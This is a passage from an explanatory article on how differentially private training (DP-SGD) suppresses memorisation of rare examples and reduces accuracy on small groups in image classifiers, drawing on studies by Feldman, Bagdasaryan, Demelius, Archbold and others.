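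The effect complicates the right to have one's data deleted. If a company removes the most exposed people's pictures at their request and retrains the network, other people may become exposed. An attacker could request deletions chosen to expose a particular person. A privacy audit therefore applies only to the exact dataset the network was trained on. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, adds that audits find the examples most open to attack, which may not be the ones the network has memorised most.

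### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy changes the training method instead of the dataset. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $R$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, means stronger protection. The constant $\delta$ allows for a small chance of failure, and people usually set it below one over the number of training examples.

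The definition limits membership inference directly. If $R$ is the set of models for which the attacker answers "yes" about a given photograph, the chance of a correct "yes" is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance of a false alarm, plus $\delta$. The table applies this bound to an attack with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, ignoring $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible detection rate |
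|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% |
| 10 | 22,026 | almost 100% |

At $\varepsilon = 5$, the limit equals the 1.5% rate that Carlini's attack reached on CIFAR-10 networks trained without privacy protection. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the limit applies to the most exposed image and the 1.5% is an average over all images. Real attacks may also fall far short of the limit. Even so, the privacy budgets of 5 to 10 that are common in image experiments give only a weak formal guarantee.

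### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which modifies ordinary training. Normally, each image in a batch has a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the loss on that image, and the weights move according to the average gradient.

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each image separately.
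2. If the gradient is longer than a fixed length $S$, shrink it to length $S$. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $zS$.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
5. Keep track of the privacy budget, since every step uses up some of it.

Clipping limits how much one image can move the weights, and the added noise is large enough to hide a movement of that size. Together they remove the signal of rare examples first. For example, training on 50,000 images for 60 epochs in batches of 250 takes 12,000 steps. Suppose the clipping norm is $S = 1$ and the noise multiplier is $z = 0.8$. A singleton has a gradient of length 10, because the network keeps getting it wrong, while a more common kind has 100 images with gradients of length 1. For simplicity, we assume that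 the gradients stay constant and that each kind pulls the weights in its own direction.

Over 60 epochs, the singleton contributes to the weight updates 60 times and the common kind 6,000 times. The random noise in each direction partly cancels, so it grows only with the square root of the number of steps and reaches about $0.8 \times \sqrt{12{,}000} \approx 88$.

| | Total pull of the singleton | Total pull of the 100 images | Typical noise |
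|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 600 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Clipping only | 60 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Noise only | 600 | 6,000 | 88 |
| Clipping and noise | 60 | 6,000 | 88 |

The singleton's signal stays larger than the noise under either change alone, but falls below it when both are applied. The common kind is barely affected, and its signal is still 68 times the noise.

### The least that privacy can cost

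DP-SGD is only one method, and a better one might lose less. Feldman derives a cost that no private learner can avoid. Suppose that, given all the other training examples, the most likely label for a singleton has probability $p$. Without the singleton's own label, no learner can be right more often than that. Privacy means that changing this one label can raise the probability of any answer by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$. A private learner therefore gets the singleton right with probability at most

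$$e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta,$$

and must get it wrong the rest of the time. By Feldman's main theorem, every singleton the learner fails to fit adds $\tau_1$ to its error on new examples.

In the earlier Zipf example, with 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 training examples and ten equally likely labels, $p = 0.1$ and the lowest possible error is 15%.

| $\varepsilon$ | Singletons the learner can fit, at most | Added error, at least |
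|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7.2 points |
| 1 | 27% | 5.8 points |
| 1.8 | 60% | 3.2 points |
| 2 | 74% | 2.1 points |
| 2.3 or more | 100% | 0 |

The result holds even for a very weak kind of privacy that protects only the labels and lets outsiders see only the model's answer to a single question. The limit is looser for subpopulations with several examples, because changing $\ell$ labels at once multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $\ell$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a learner can fit up to 74% of the pairs, and the limit disappears for groups of three.

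With ten classes (the last row of the table), the corollary implies no loss once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2.3, yet private networks lose a lot of accuracy at $\varepsilon$ of 5 to 10. Most of that loss must come from the training method, which suppresses rare examples more than differential privacy requires. Feldman expects better techniques to close some of the gap, but not all.

### When whole examples must be kept

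Feldman's corollary is about labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* goes further and describes problems in which an accurate model must contain nearly all the details of some training examples.

In one classification problem, each example is a string of $d$ zeros and ones from one of many clusters, and the task is to name the cluster. Within each cluster, the values at certain positions are fixed and the rest are random. A learner with only one example from a cluster can't tell which positions are fixed, so it has to store the irrelevant random values too.

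Suppose each example is a binary string of 1,000 positions, and each cluster fixes the values at 200 of them and leaves the rest random. A new string will match a singleton, the only training example from its cluster, in about 600 positions if it comes from the same cluster and about 500 if it comes from another. The standard deviation is about 16, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. If the learner saves space by keeping only 100 positions, the expected matches fall to 60 and 50, with a standard deviation of about 5. Among 1,000 other clusters, about 28 would then match at least as well as the right one.

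Brown and colleagues prove that, for one task, any learner close to the best possible accuracy must retain an amount of information proportional to $nd$, the size of the training set. This counts only information specific to the training examples, because it is measured for an observer who already knows the underlying distribution. For a second task, modelled on predicting the next word in a text, they show that the model must encode a large subset of its examples almost completely, even though a far smaller model would suffice with enough data.

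Differential privacy limits how much information a model can contain about its training set, which limits the accuracy a private learner can reach on long-tailed data. To do better, the learner would need details of unique examples from small subpopulations, which are also the most likely to be sensitive. In experiments with artificial data, Brown and colleagues recovered such examples from ordinary classifiers by querying them, such as by searching for an input that the classifier assigned to the example's class with high probability.

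The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which the paper calls a significant simplification for language and images. The theorems also concern how much information a model contains, not whether an attacker could extract it in a reasonable time.

### Which groups lose accuracy

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that training with DP-SGD widens existing accuracy gaps. For example, a gender classifier trained this way lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones.

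That network trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and the test set had the same proportions, so it included only about 83 darker-skinned faces. Those faces also came mainly from a different dataset, so differences in photographic style may account for some of the gap. A second experiment avoids this problem by using 60,000 faces from a single dataset. Its networks predicted age, and the results were split into 72 groups by age, gender and skin colour. Private networks tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and the groups with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training lost the most accuracy.

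Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used iNaturalist photographs in eight broad classes, ranging from 20,574 photographs of birds to 1,119 of ray-finned fish. At $\varepsilon = 4.67$, the private network nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes but did much worse on the small ones. Both networks classified reptiles well even though they were relatively scarce, so class size alone doesn't determine the loss of accuracy.

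The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on MNIST in which the number of 8s was cut from 5,851 to 500 and the other digits were left alone. Training used $S = 1$, $z = 0.8$, batches of 256 and 60 epochs, which gave $\varepsilon = 6.23$. These settings are close to those in the example above.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
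| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Accuracy on 2s, which kept all their images, fell only from 99% to 98%. As in the example, the combination lowers accuracy far more than either change alone. A random batch contained only two or three 8s. Under private training, their average gradient rose to a length of 170 and was still 110 at the end, a sign that the network had not learned them. Clipping, however, cut each 8's gradient to length 1. Training for longer used up more of the privacy budget without closing the accuracy gap.

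Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose the digit that the ordinary network missed most often, so the 8 was hard as well as rare. The result shows that private training can hurt a class of 500 examples, not only singletons, which makes it more worrying for groups such as blond men in CelebA.

### A theory of private training on the tail

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, worked out mathematically how DP-SGD affects a simple two-layer network. Each example in their model has two parts. One is a signal $u_k$ that every example of class $k$ shares. The other is random "noise", but its pattern depends on the class, so a network can use it as a clue if it memorises enough of it. (This noise is part of the data, unlike the noise that DP-SGD adds.)

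They define long-tailed examples as those whose noise part lines up strongly with the weights of an ordinarily trained network. The number $L$ says how strongly. Their bounds on the error shrink as the following quantities grow, the first for all examples and the second for long-tailed ones:

$$n_k \Lambda_k \lVert u_k \rVert^2 - n\sigma \lVert u_k \rVert \sqrt{2 \log(2/\delta')}$$

$$L \sqrt{n_k}\, \Lambda_k \lVert A_k^\top A_k \rVert_F - n\sigma \sqrt{d + L^2}\, \lVert A_k \rVert_{\text{op}}$$

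Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$, $n$ is the total number of training examples, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The factor $\Lambda_k$ falls as clipping gets stricter, $A_k$ describes the class's noise pattern, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise added for privacy, and $\delta'$ is the probability that the bound fails.

The first term in each line is what the network learns, and the second is the loss from privacy noise. The shared signal grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the memorised pattern grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. The noise also harms the memorised pattern more, because that pattern is spread over many dimensions. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\delta' = 0.01$, the noise is multiplied by at least 32 in the second line and by 3.3 in the first. Clipping weakens both kinds of learning. Under ordinary training, examples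 that are more atypical (with a larger $L$) can have a lower error bound, but this benefit disappears with enough privacy noise.

The bounds are upper limits on the error, so a larger bound for long-tailed examples doesn't prove that their error is larger. The definition of "long-tailed" also doesn't depend on how often similar examples occur, which is what makes an example rare in Feldman's theory. The proofs assume that the signals of different classes are at right angles, that the network is very large relative to the dataset, and that each batch contains at least a fixed share of the training set. A second theoretical paper, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), does include group sizes, and attributes unequal losses to clipping, data imbalance, and differences in the strength of groups' features.

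Zhang and colleagues tested their predictions at $\varepsilon = 8$. On artificial data with five classes and 500 training examples, ordinary networks did well even with almost no shared signal, if the classes' noise patterns were distinct enough. Private networks did well only with a strong shared signal, however distinct the patterns were. These results directly support the claim that private training prevents the network from using memorised patterns.

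In an experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, test images were ranked by how much each one adds to the variation within its class. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on the images that add the most and the least, but networks trained privately were markedly less accurate on those that add the most. Because these images look unusual, the result supports the view that private training reduces accuracy on atypical images. It doesn't show whether the ordinary networks had needed to memorise similar training images to classify them correctly.

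### Reducing the loss

Larger batches can reduce the loss. In the numerical example, batches of 2,500 would mean 1,200 steps instead of 12,000, and the total noise would fall from 88 to 28, less than half of the singleton's pull of 60. Larger batches also narrowed the gap between 8s and 2s in Bagdasaryan's MNIST networks. But each image is then used in a larger share of the steps, which raises $\varepsilon$ if the noise added at each step stays the same.

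Another approach is to start from a network pretrained on public images, so it has less to learn from the private data. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) fine-tuned large pretrained models with differential privacy and came within a few percentage points of the best non-private accuracy on four datasets, two of them medical. The private medical classifiers had no larger performance gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones.

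Pretraining doesn't guarantee that private training will leave the gaps between groups unchanged. Bagdasaryan's face and iNaturalist networks started from ImageNet, and their gaps still grew under private training. The 2023 models were far stronger, which may explain the difference. The result probably also depends on whether the public images cover the rare cases, and many species are rare on the web too. Even when demographic groups lose the same amount of accuracy, unusual images within each group may lose more.

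Feldman suggests giving groups different privacy budgets. In his earlier example, limiting memorisation lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for the large group and 3.5 for the small group, and this limit corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 1.8$ for a private learner. Raising the small group's budget to about 2.1 would reduce its loss to 1.5 points as well. This small increase weakens the guarantee for the people whose pictures are more likely to be singletons. He proposes it only if the gain in accuracy justifies the added risk, and does not test it.

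### How much of the gap remains

De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that private training need not widen accuracy gaps if settings such as the learning rate are tuned for it, rather than copied from the best non-private network. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets, including CelebA. The CelebA networks predicted gender, and the gap was measured as the difference in accuracy between faces with and without eyeglasses. For MNIST, the researchers removed about 90% of the 8s and compared accuracy on 8s and 2s. All the private networks had $\varepsilon = 5$.

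| | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap | MNIST accuracy | MNIST gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 5.4 points | 97.8% | 8.8 points |
| DP-SGD, settings reused | 93.8% | 9.1 points | 89.8% | 33.4 points |
| DP-SGD, settings tuned | 94.4% | 9.3 points | 91.9% | 36.3 points |
| Global-Adapt, settings tuned | 94.6% | 8.0 points | 92.3% | 25.6 points |

Tuning improved overall accuracy but did not narrow either gap. It did help on some of the other datasets, so the 2023 claim holds only in some cases. Tuning also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the chosen settings reveal something about the data. Demelius and colleagues did not account for this, so the true $\varepsilon$ of their tuned networks is somewhat higher than 5.

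Global-Adapt is a variant of DP-SGD that shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of only the long ones, which preserves their relative sizes. It removed about 33% of the gap that tuned DP-SGD had added on CelebA, and about 39% on MNIST. In the numerical example, shrinking every gradient tenfold would cut the common kind's pull to 600, but the singleton's would still be 60, below the noise of 88, which may be why Global-Adapt doesn't remove more of the gap. Demelius and colleagues found that, over the full range of settings, Global-Adapt was usually at least as good as DP-SGD but not consistently better.

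The CelebA gap is probably larger than it looks. Faces with eyeglasses make up 6.5% of the training images. If the test set has the same share and these are the faces with lower accuracy, tuned DP-SGD reduced accuracy by about 5.4 points for them and about 1.4 points for everyone else. But eyeglasses are only moderately rare, appearing in more than 10,000 training images, and accuracy could fall further for blond men, who are rarer.

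Rarity is a poor guide to which CelebA attributes lose the most classifier performance when the training images are generated privately. Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, pretrained an image generator on 100,000 computer-rendered faces and fine-tuned it privately on CelebA or on FairFace, a dataset with labels for race, gender and age. They trained classifiers on the generated faces, tested them on real ones, and compared each attribute's frequency with the relative loss in the classifiers' AUC (0.5 means guessing).

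| | Average AUC | Correlation between frequency and loss |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, no privacy | 0.89 | – |
| CelebA, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 0.79 | −0.08 |
| CelebA, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| FairFace, no privacy | 0.87 | – |
| FairFace, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 0.60 | −0.73 |
| FairFace, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.51 | 0.02 |

On FairFace at $\varepsilon = 10$, rarer groups clearly lost more. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the classifiers were close to guessing for every group, which left little room for differences. On CelebA, the correlation between rarity and loss was negligible at both budgets. Smiling, which appears in almost half of the images, lost a lot, as did eyeglasses and neckties. Archbold and colleagues suggest that these attributes depend on a small part of the picture, so noise destroys them more easily than attributes with clues all over the face. The generated images were only 64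 pixels wide, which would make small details even more fragile.

These correlations cover single attributes, but blond men are a rare combination of two. Neither Demelius's nor Archbold's team reports results for blond men, so the CelebA figures don't show how much private training would reduce the model's performance on that group.
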